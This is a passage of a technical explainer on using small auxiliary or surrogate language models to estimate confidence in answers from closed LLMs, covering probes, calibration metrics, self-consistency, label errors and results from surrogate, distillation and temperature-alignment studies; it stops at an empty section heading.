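# Using small auxiliary models to estimate confidence in large black-box language model generators

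## What a confidence estimate is and what an outside model can see

A large language model (LLM) writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so it is useful to have a confidence estimate for each answer, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. With a good estimate, a user can accept some answers, check others, and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model.

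Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers. A customer sends a question through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back, usually without a reliable probability or any view of the computation behind it. To estimate how likely the text is to be correct, researchers have run a second model, often a far smaller one, alongside the large one. The large model is the *generator*, and any smaller or separate model that helps estimate its chance of being right is an *auxiliary model*. How well an auxiliary model can judge an answer it did not write depends first on what exactly it has to estimate.

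### The probability of being right

The target is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}, \text{answer}).$$

A language model already supplies a probability, but of something else. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product over the $L$ tokens of an answer is the probability of that exact string:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

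Each token's probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, even if the longer answer only puts the same fact into a fuller sentence. An answer's probability also falls when the same meaning can be worded in other ways. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice test with an extra option that is a synonym of an existing one. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each looks less likely than the original option did, although the probability of their shared meaning hasn't changed. The same effect is present in free-text answers, which can be worded in a great many ways.

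A written answer's probability is generally a poor guide to its correctness, even after correcting for length. Kapoor and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. When the answer was a single letter, the probability of that letter separated right from wrong answers, and did so better in stronger models. When the models wrote their answers out, perplexity (a length-normalised form of the string's probability) generally did not predict correctness, and stronger models brought no comparable improvement. The direction of the relationship can also change. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, with the same weights, a higher answer probability went with correct answers when reasoning mode was off and with errors when it was on.

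### What each level of access lets a user read

Under *black-box* access, the user sees only the generator's text. *Grey-box* access adds the probabilities the generator gave its tokens. *White-box* access adds the weights and internal states, which in practice means that the user runs the model. Papers use these terms inconsistently, so two papers on "black-box" methods may assume different levels of access. Kapoor and colleagues count token probabilities as black-box because sampling can approximate them. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) counts them as white-box.

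An auxiliary model gives its user white-box access to itself but no additional access to the generator. It can process the question and the finished answer, and the user can inspect everything that happens inside it as it does. The user still cannot see the generator's internal states or the alternatives that the generator came close to writing.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for the token, a list of numbers often several thousand long, called a *hidden state*. An *embedding* is a single vector for a whole text. Researchers often get one by averaging hidden states or by taking the hidden state at the last token, which is the only position that can draw on the whole text in a model that reads from left to right.

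A *probe* is a small classifier that turns such a vector $h$ into a probability. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy vector $h = (2, -1)$ with weights $(0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.2$. The sum is $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.9$, and $\sigma(0.9)$ is about 0.71, so the probe puts the chance of a correct answer at 71%. To find the weights, one collects $N$ graded answers, sets $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and minimises

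$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first part becomes very large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with four thousand weights and one thousand training examples can fit those examples perfectly and fail on new ones. The language model does not change. The choice of layer and token to read is part of the method. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used the last token at whichever layer did best on validation data.

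### Ranking, calibration and abstention

Suppose an estimator scores five answers, of which the third and the fifth are wrong.

| Score | Correct? | Coverage if the user stops here | Accuracy of the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 0.8 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 0.7 | no | 60% | 67% |
| 0.6 | yes | 80% | 75% |
| 0.3 | no | 100% | 60% |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The estimator ranks five pairs correctly, but in the sixth it scores the wrong answer at 0.7 and the correct answer at 0.6. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

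*Selective prediction* uses the ranking to keep only answers with confidence above a threshold. The user abstains on the rest or passes them on. Coverage is the share of answers kept. In the example, accuracy rises from 60% at full coverage to 100% at 40% coverage. The rise is uneven because dropping the answer with confidence 0.6 discards a correct one.

Calibration is a different property: among answers with a score of 0.7, about 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

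$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

With all five answers in one bin, mean confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.60, so ECE is 0.06. ECE rises to 0.34 if each answer gets its own bin. Five answers are far too few to measure ECE properly, but it also depends on the bins in larger samples.

A worse weakness of ECE is that it can be zero for an estimator that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. An estimator that gives every answer the score 0.6 matches the overall accuracy exactly, so its ECE is zero. But because right and wrong answers get the same score, its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with a simulation of 100,000 questions, where an estimator that always output the average accuracy had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. The Brier score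 is less prone to this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and it is 0.158 for the five scores in the table and 0.24 for the constant 0.6.

In the same simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a random difficulty and built an estimator that used only that difficulty, not the answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost perfect calibration. An estimator can therefore have a respectable AUROC just by detecting hard questions, without using the answer.

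Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change ECE but not AUROC, because it preserves their order. A modest set of graded answers is often enough to fit such a rescaling. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted a single scaling parameter for GPT-4o's answer probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and reported an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is therefore more useful for comparing sources of signal, though calibration matters once someone has to act on the number itself.

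### Asking the generator, and asking it again

Two methods need no auxiliary estimator and work with black-box access. Any auxiliary model has to beat them to be worth running.

One way to estimate confidence with little compute is to ask the generator how confident it is. How well this works varies greatly between generators. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, given a minimal prompt, output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time and that its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.783. Improving on figures this poor is only weak evidence that an auxiliary model estimates confidence well.

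Larger models do better, but unevenly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, found that stated confidence averaged 88% while accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence.

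The strong models of early 2026 are still poorly calibrated on very hard questions. In the February 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-reviewed questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro had calibration errors of 46% and 49%. Scale Labs computes this error from stated confidence as a root mean square, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does. Gemini's error is close to what a model with its accuracy would get by stating near-certainty on every answer.

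A model's confidence scores can rank its correct answers above its wrong ones even when the scores are poorly calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so the true values could be a good deal lower, but this is still a much more demanding baseline than a 4-billion-parameter model sets. The scores also depend on how the confidence question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased it and kept the answers fixed, scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

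The other method is to ask the generator the same question several times and measure how much the samples agree. With $K$ samples, the confidence estimate is the share that give the most common answer. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, so that two wordings of one claim count as agreement. *Semantic entropy* measures how spread out the answers are over these groups. Each sample requires a full generation, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the grouping needs on the order of $K^2$ comparisons with another model.

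A more serious problem than cost is that a generator that has learned something false can repeat it in every sample. Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples per question and separated errors that recurred in all of them from errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the recurring ones with 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size while recurring errors stayed about as frequent or increased, so recurring errors made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

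*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness across 265,000 samples. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's fifty samples agreed on an answer to a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and Ding did not record which version answered in the main runs, but newer models show the pattern too. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

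Reasoning appears to make errors more uniform. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, and it rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on a mathematics benchmark. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which roughly offset the harm to majority voting but does little to help someone spot the errors that remain.

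Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its sampled answers helps more than extending either method alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. In mathematics, one stated confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.713, and agreement among eight samples gave 0.794. Averaging stated confidence with agreement over two samples gave 0.842. In the humanities, the figures were 0.685, 0.713 and 0.749. A fair test of an auxiliary model should include this combination, since it needs no training and only one extra call to the generator.

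An outside model can help most with errors that the generator repeats, provided that it does not make the same errors itself. The evidence on whether models share errors is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a recurring error. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller Claude models and GPT models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance.

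### Where the correctness labels come from

Every figure above depends on a decision about which answers were correct. Researchers normally compare the generator's answer with a benchmark's answer key. For multiple choice or a number, an exact match is enough. For free text, they use a measure of word overlap such as ROUGE-L with a cut-off, a similarity between embeddings, or a *judge model*, which is another LLM that reads the answer and the reference and returns a verdict. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Judge models appeared in 26 of them, overlap measures in 19 and human labels in six. Of the 61 papers that used an automated grader, 14 had checked it against human judgments.

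The answer key can be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be incorrect, which makes the calibration errors reported on that benchmark harder to interpret. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer that their matching rule had marked wrong. One key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. In other cases, the rule had rejected a correct name because it was written in a different form. Correcting these errors and removing one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.

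Such mistakes can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the third answer in the table, which has a score of 0.7, was right and the grader misread it. AUROC then rises from 0.83 to 1. Accuracy becomes 80% against a mean confidence of 66%, so an estimator that looked slightly overconfident is actually underconfident.

The pattern of grading errors matters as much as their number. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that grading errors independent of the confidence score add noise to AUROC, at worst pulling it toward 0.5, but favour no method. Errors that correlate with the score bias the comparison. Their main example is answer length. The probability of a string falls as it gets longer, and ROUGE-L in its common form also penalises long answers. When a verbose correct answer has a low probability and is graded as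 wrong, the confidence method is wrongly credited with detecting an error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a deliberate choice of grading function can raise a favoured method's ranking, even when that method only measures answer length.

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 samples. They add that a judge could inflate a confidence method's results if it is also part of that method. This is a real risk when the same LLM serves as both auxiliary model and judge. Ilia and Aziz found that grading errors hurt the best estimators most. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels and lost 0.11 on average even under the better automated graders, while the weakest of the seven methods lost 0.07. A small lead in a published comparison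 may therefore reflect the choice of grader more than the quality of the estimators. Grading errors affect trained estimators twice, because the same kind of label is used to train the probe and to score it, and the probe learns to predict the grader's verdicts.

### Three places to look for a signal

The first possible source of a confidence estimate is the auxiliary model's own representations. An open model can act as a *surrogate*, whose token probabilities are used in place of the generator's, or as an *observer*, which processes the finished answer so that a probe can be applied to its hidden states. Both uses assume that signs of difficulty or falsehood in one model tend to appear in another, and both need only the generator's text.

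A second source is the generator's internal states, which a *self-probe* reads directly. There is reason to expect these states to contain information that the text omits. Kumaran and colleagues decoded hidden states just before the answer and concluded that answer probabilities and stated confidence each capture only part of a richer internal signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that well-calibrated information about accuracy lies along one direction in the hidden states and stated confidence along another, nearly orthogonal one. But a self-probe needs white-box access, so it can't be used on a closed generator. It can only be run on open models, to estimate what an outside model misses.

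The remaining source is the record of past answers. A *correctness model* is a language model fine-tuned to output the probability that an answer is correct. Given enough graded examples, it can learn which subjects and which kinds of answer tend to go wrong. The record can contain information about a particular generator that a single answer can't reveal. Either someone has to grade that generator's answers, or the estimator has to use the records of other generators and rely on them getting the same things wrong.

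## Experiments that borrow an open model's probabilities

An open model that attempts the same question is the easiest source of a probability for a closed generator's answer. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar proposed this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (November 2023), when neither GPT-4 nor Claude-v1.3 returned token probabilities. They took the answers from the closed models and the confidence from a surrogate, Llama 2, an open model from Meta that was clearly weaker than GPT-4. The method needs no training or graded answers, but it assumes that questions hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

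### The answer from one model, the confidence from another

The test used twelve multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MedQA (medical licensing questions) and eight subjects from MMLU, with up to 250 questions from each. GPT-4 answered each question and stated its confidence in the same reply. Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, then answered the question independently. The probability it gave to its own choice served as the confidence in GPT-4's choice:

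$$C_S(x) = \max_{y}\; p_S(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ runs over the options and $p_S$ is the surrogate's probability. GPT-4's answer does not appear in the formula.

The paper's main measure is the area under the coverage-accuracy curve (AUC, not to be confused with AUROC), which is the accuracy of the kept answers averaged over all levels of coverage. For the five scored answers in the previous section's table, it is roughly the average of the last column, 80%. Random scores get the generator's overall accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. A perfect ranking gets $a - a\ln a$ for a generator with accuracy $a$, because the kept answers are all correct until coverage reaches $a$, after which their accuracy is $a$ divided by the coverage. Averaged over GPT-4's accuracies on the twelve datasets, this maximum is about 95%.

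| Confidence in GPT-4's answers | AUC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Surrogate alone | 82.1% | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Stated confidence, surrogate breaks ties | 83.0% | 0.692 | 0.173 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated confidence with sampling | 82.8% | 0.719 | 0.187 |
| Mixture with sampling | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

The surrogate alone had a higher AUC than stated confidence on nine of the twelve datasets, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. The two were almost level by AUROC, and the surrogate was less well calibrated, presumably because Llama 2's confidence reflects its own lower accuracy of 58.8%. The surrogate helped weaker generators more. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.514, and Llama 2's probabilities raised that to 0.708. For Claude-v1.3, they raised AUROC from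 0.637 to 0.671.

Combining the two signals worked better than either alone. The mixture is a weighted average of the generator's stated confidence $C_G$ and the surrogate's confidence:

$$C(x) = (1-\alpha)\,C_G(x) + \alpha\, C_S(x).$$

The best weight $\alpha$ was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3. Shrivastava and colleagues chose these weights for their average performance across the tasks, so the mixture's figures may be slightly too high. But an $\alpha$ of 0.001, which needs no tuning, kept 86% of the mixture's AUC gain for GPT-4.

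Such a small weight is enough because GPT-4's stated confidence was coarse. Over all twelve datasets it took only eight different values, and on half of the questions it was exactly 0.9, so those answers were tied. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and the surrogate's confidence is 0.8 on the first question and 0.3 on the second. With $\alpha = 0.001$ the scores become 0.8999 and 0.8994, so the first answer ranks higher. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 can't rise above 0.8002, so the surrogate breaks ties without otherwise changing GPT-4's ordering.

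The surrogate also improved repeated sampling. Drawing five replies from GPT-4 and combining their stated confidences gave an AUC of 82.8%, and mixing in Llama 2's probabilities raised it to 84.6%. These gains were measured on 2023 generators. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, the stated confidence of strong 2026 models ranked answers far better than GPT-4's did here, which leaves less room for a surrogate to help.

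Weaker surrogates also helped. Llama 2 13B answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly, but mixing in its probabilities still gave 66% of the AUC gain from the 70B version. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the 70B model's larger gain to its stronger tendency to fail on the same questions as GPT-4. The correlation between GPT-4's correctness and the surrogate's was 0.39 for the 70B model and 0.19 for the 13B model.

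The results behind this average vary widely between datasets. On conceptual physics, the surrogate raised AUROC from 0.522 to 0.648. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was about 0.54, well below the 0.665 for stated confidence. This is likely because Llama 2 can assign a very high probability to a popular misconception, and that probability then doesn't indicate whether GPT-4 chose the same option.

### Scoring the answer the generator gave

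This problem can arise on any dataset, because the surrogate may be confident in a different answer. Suppose Llama 2 puts 85% of its probability on option B and GPT-4 chooses C. The substitution method assigns GPT-4's answer a confidence of 0.85, although the surrogate gives that answer at most 0.15. The obvious repair is to run the question and the generator's answer through the surrogate and read off the probability of each token the generator wrote. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the surrogate's perplexity is

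$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

and a high value means that the surrogate found the answer surprising. The price is that wording matters again. A correct answer in a style that the surrogate would not have used also looks surprising.

In an early test, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared how well GPT-3's own token probabilities and LLaMA-30B's could identify false sentences in GPT-3's writing. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, nearly all about individual people, and the researchers labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained false information. The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random score gets 73.0%, the share of false sentences. The average negative log-probability of a sentence's tokens scored 83.2% when computed with GPT-3 but 75.4% with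 LLaMA, barely better than random.

Across whole passages, GPT-3's average surprise had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of inaccuracy, compared with 0.22 for LLaMA's. When Manakul and colleagues used only the most surprising token in each sentence, LLaMA's correlation was −0.23, meaning that those tokens tended to be slightly more surprising in the more accurate passages. Two other open models, OPT-30B and GPT-NeoX, performed close to chance. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models generate text in different styles, so a surrogate can give even a common word a low probability if it would have phrased the sentence differently.

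LLaMA's entropy did better than its surprise, with 80.8% on sentences and a correlation of 0.34 on passages. Entropy measures how widely the surrogate spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, which roughly reflects how hard the next token is for it to predict. It depends on the text so far but not on which token the generator wrote next, so it doesn't penalize an unusual word at that position, but it also can't detect a wrong one.

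Another response was to weight the tokens unequally. Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed Focus, which also scores text with a proxy model. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), Focus concentrates on the most informative keywords, accounts for unreliable tokens earlier in the text, and adjusts for properties of the token itself. The survey reports that it outperformed earlier uncertainty-based methods. A later benchmark, *HalluEntity* (2025), tested how well five such methods could locate the false parts of a text. None did this well, largely because they flagged too much. Further adjustments for linguistic properties improved Focus, but the underlying token probabilities did not separate false content from true content well.

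The most systematic recent test of token scoring is *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026). It paired seven open models of 0.27 to 8 billion parameters, with one model answering and another scoring the answer in a single pass. On MMLU, the scoring model's perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's entropy, and its AUROC was higher in 12 of 15 pairs. MMLU answers are short choices among fixed options, so wording hardly matters. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the answering model's entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.779 compared with 0.750 for the scoring model's perplexity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written-out solutions, both measures were weak, at 0.584 for entropy and 0.623 for perplexity.

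Gorbett and Jana also tested a cruder method that often did as well as perplexity or better. They had the second model answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched. In pairs where the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate, this check had an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, against 0.749 for perplexity. On the mathematics problems it reached 0.898, against 0.623. Matching answers takes more compute because the second model has to generate text, but a user with enough compute to do this gains little from perplexity on these tasks.

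These results also cover only the easier case, in which the scoring model is at least as accurate as the answering model and could often flag an error because it knew the right answer. Someone with an open model stronger than the generator could use its answers directly. In the pair with the closest trivia accuracy, one percentage point apart, the perplexity signal's AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance, while the answering model's own entropy had 0.847. Gorbett and Jana point out that they did not test a scoring model weaker than the answering model, as a small open model checking a frontier generator usually would be.

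### Training the surrogate to imitate the generator

If differences in style weaken the signal, the surrogate could first learn to write like the generator. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The method needs only the generator's text and uses no grades.

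The training data come from 100 prompts, half from real chatbot conversations and half from the dataset used for evaluation. The generator writes 15 responses to each prompt, one at a temperature near zero, which gives its most likely response, and 14 with more randomness. Cui and colleagues discard very short or repetitive responses, then keep the low-temperature response and the nine others most similar to it in meaning. This leaves 1,000 examples of what the generator typically writes, whether or not it is true.

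The surrogate then learns from two signals at once. An imitation loss rewards it for giving high probability to the generator's responses, token by token. The second signal comes from a *discriminator*, a small classifier built on GPT-2 that learns to tell the generator's responses from the surrogate's. The surrogate minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bigl\langle \log p_S(y_G \mid x)\bigr\rangle \;-\; \lambda \,\bigl\langle \log D(x, y_S)\bigr\rangle,$$

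where $y_G$ is a response from the generator, $y_S$ one from the surrogate, and the angle brackets stand for averages over the training data. $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a response came from the generator, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Training alternates, with two updates of the discriminator for each update of the surrogate. By the end, the discriminator's confidence differed by only about 0.005 between the two sources.

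To score a new answer, Cui and colleagues run it through the trained surrogate and read the *logits*, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into token probabilities. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. With only two tokens, for example, logits of 10 and 9 give the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, as logits of 2 and 1. The method treats the level as information about how much the model knows. It interprets the $K$ largest logits as the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The parameters act like counts of evidence, so larger values mean that the split between the options is better established. Negative logits count as zero evidence.

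Two formulas then describe each position in the answer. With $\alpha_0$ as the sum of the $\alpha_k$ and $\psi$ as the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), they are

$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}.$$

The first, *aleatoric uncertainty* (AU), is the average entropy of the token probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. It is high when several tokens are plausible, as when a question has more than one correct answer. The second, *epistemic uncertainty* (EU), is high when total evidence is low. In the toy example with $K = 2$, the logits 10 and 9 give AU = 0.67 and EU = 0.10, while the logits 2 and 1 give 0.50 and 0.40. The reliability of a position is $-\text{AU} \times \text{EU}$, which is −0.06 in the first case and −0.20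 in the second. The second case therefore counts as less reliable, although both have the same softmax probabilities.

The final score is the average reliability of the least reliable 20% of tokens. Most tokens in an answer are grammatical filler that any model predicts easily, so including them would give less weight to the few that state the claim. In a test with Llama 2 70B as the generator, averaging over the five least reliable tokens gave a slightly higher AUROC than averaging over all tokens (0.711 versus 0.705).

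Neither formula includes the token that the generator wrote at the position being scored. GPT-4's first token therefore has no effect on the score at the first position and can affect only the scores at later positions. For short factual answers, this makes the method closer to measuring the surrogate's own uncertainty about the question than its description suggests.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on 800 questions from each of three datasets, TruthfulQA, the biomedical set BioASQ and the trivia set TriviaQA. For GPT-4, the AUROCs were 0.808, 0.699 and 0.689, with a mean of 0.732. The best of five sampling-based methods averaged 0.620. The paper's headline improvement of 18.2% is relative, and the absolute difference is about 11 points of AUROC. The comparison leaves out GPT-4's stated confidence, a baseline that requires less computation. The largest margin was on TruthfulQA, where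 an answer counted as correct if its automatically measured similarity to the reference passed a threshold. On the other two datasets, a judge model graded the answers.

The surrogate achieves most of this performance without being trained to imitate the generator. On TruthfulQA, the same 3B model had an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-4's answers before distillation and 0.808 after it. The best sampling-based method had 0.661, so about four-fifths of the improvement over that method was present without distillation. Distillation also added only two to three points with Llama 2 70B and Qwen3-32B as generators.

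The Dirichlet formulas also help a little, but not in every case. When Cui and colleagues replaced them with the plain entropy of the surrogate's token probabilities, the mean for GPT-4 fell from 0.732 to 0.702. For Qwen3-32B, plain entropy scored higher on two of the three datasets (0.713 against 0.694 on TriviaQA and 0.687 against 0.657 on BioASQ).

Two of the generators were open, so Cui and colleagues could also compare the surrogate with a method that applies the Dirichlet idea to the generator's own logits. With Qwen3-32B, the logit-based method scored higher on TriviaQA (0.752 to 0.694), while the surrogate scored higher on TruthfulQA (0.748 to 0.660) and slightly higher on BioASQ. With Llama 2 70B, the surrogate scored higher on all three. A surrogate can thus compete with a generator's output scores, but the comparison did not cover the generator's hidden states.

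For Llama 2 70B's answers on TruthfulQA, the distilled surrogate with 3 billion parameters did best, reaching 0.802, compared with 0.777 for the 1-billion surrogate and 0.780 for the 8-billion one. Cui and colleagues argue that the smallest lacks capacity and that the largest starts to share the overconfidence of big models. That is possible, but gaps of about two points on 800 questions from one dataset could partly be chance. In experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, which used much larger models and a different scoring method, the larger surrogate did better.

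### Borrowing calibration instead of a score

A surrogate can also do the more limited job of correcting confidence scores that the generator already provides. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known side effect of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant. Pretraining on large amounts of text tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, but post-training tends to make the model overconfident. The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by a number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers the model's confidence. Finding the right $\tau$ normally requires graded answers, which Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

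The first approach was to choose the $\tau$ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to those of a pretrained model on the same ungraded questions. This made the post-trained model underconfident, because when the two models choose different answers, the pretrained model's confidence refers to its own answer, which is more often wrong. Suppose they disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the post-trained model is right 60% of the time and the pretrained model 20%. Even if the pretrained model is perfectly calibrated, copying its confidence understates the post-trained model's overall accuracy by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 12 percentage points.

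Disagreements also distort the fit. Suppose that, on a question with four options, the post-trained model strongly prefers A, while the pretrained model gives A only 10% and B 70%. Raising the temperature makes the post-trained model less sure of A but cannot make it prefer B, and the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives every option 25%. Luo and colleagues present this as a general result for any question on which the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true with two options, but with more, the best temperature can be finite if the pretrained model favours an option that the post-trained model ranks a close second. Still, when they fitted the temperature on disagreements alone, it kept rising during training, as they had predicted.

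*Disagreement-aware confidence alignment*, their solution, ignores those questions. With $p_i(x)$ as the pretrained model's probability for option $i$ and $q_i(x;\tau)$ as the post-trained model's probability at temperature $\tau$, the loss for a question is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau; x) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{both models choose the same option}\}\;\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x;\tau)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the models agree, the pretrained model's confidence applies to the answer they share, so it is a reasonable target.

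The pretrained model can come from a different developer than the generator. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with three small pretrained models. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B, 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.0% with Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, the method cut the post-trained Gemma-3-12B's ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for temperature scaling on the few graded examples available.

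The method is less widely applicable than these figures suggest, because it requires grey-box access to the generator's probabilities for the answer options. It also transfers only one number per dataset, the temperature, which improves calibration but does little for ranking. Luo and colleagues set this temperature using only the questions on which the models agree, but apply it to every question.

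### Whether small models register difficulty

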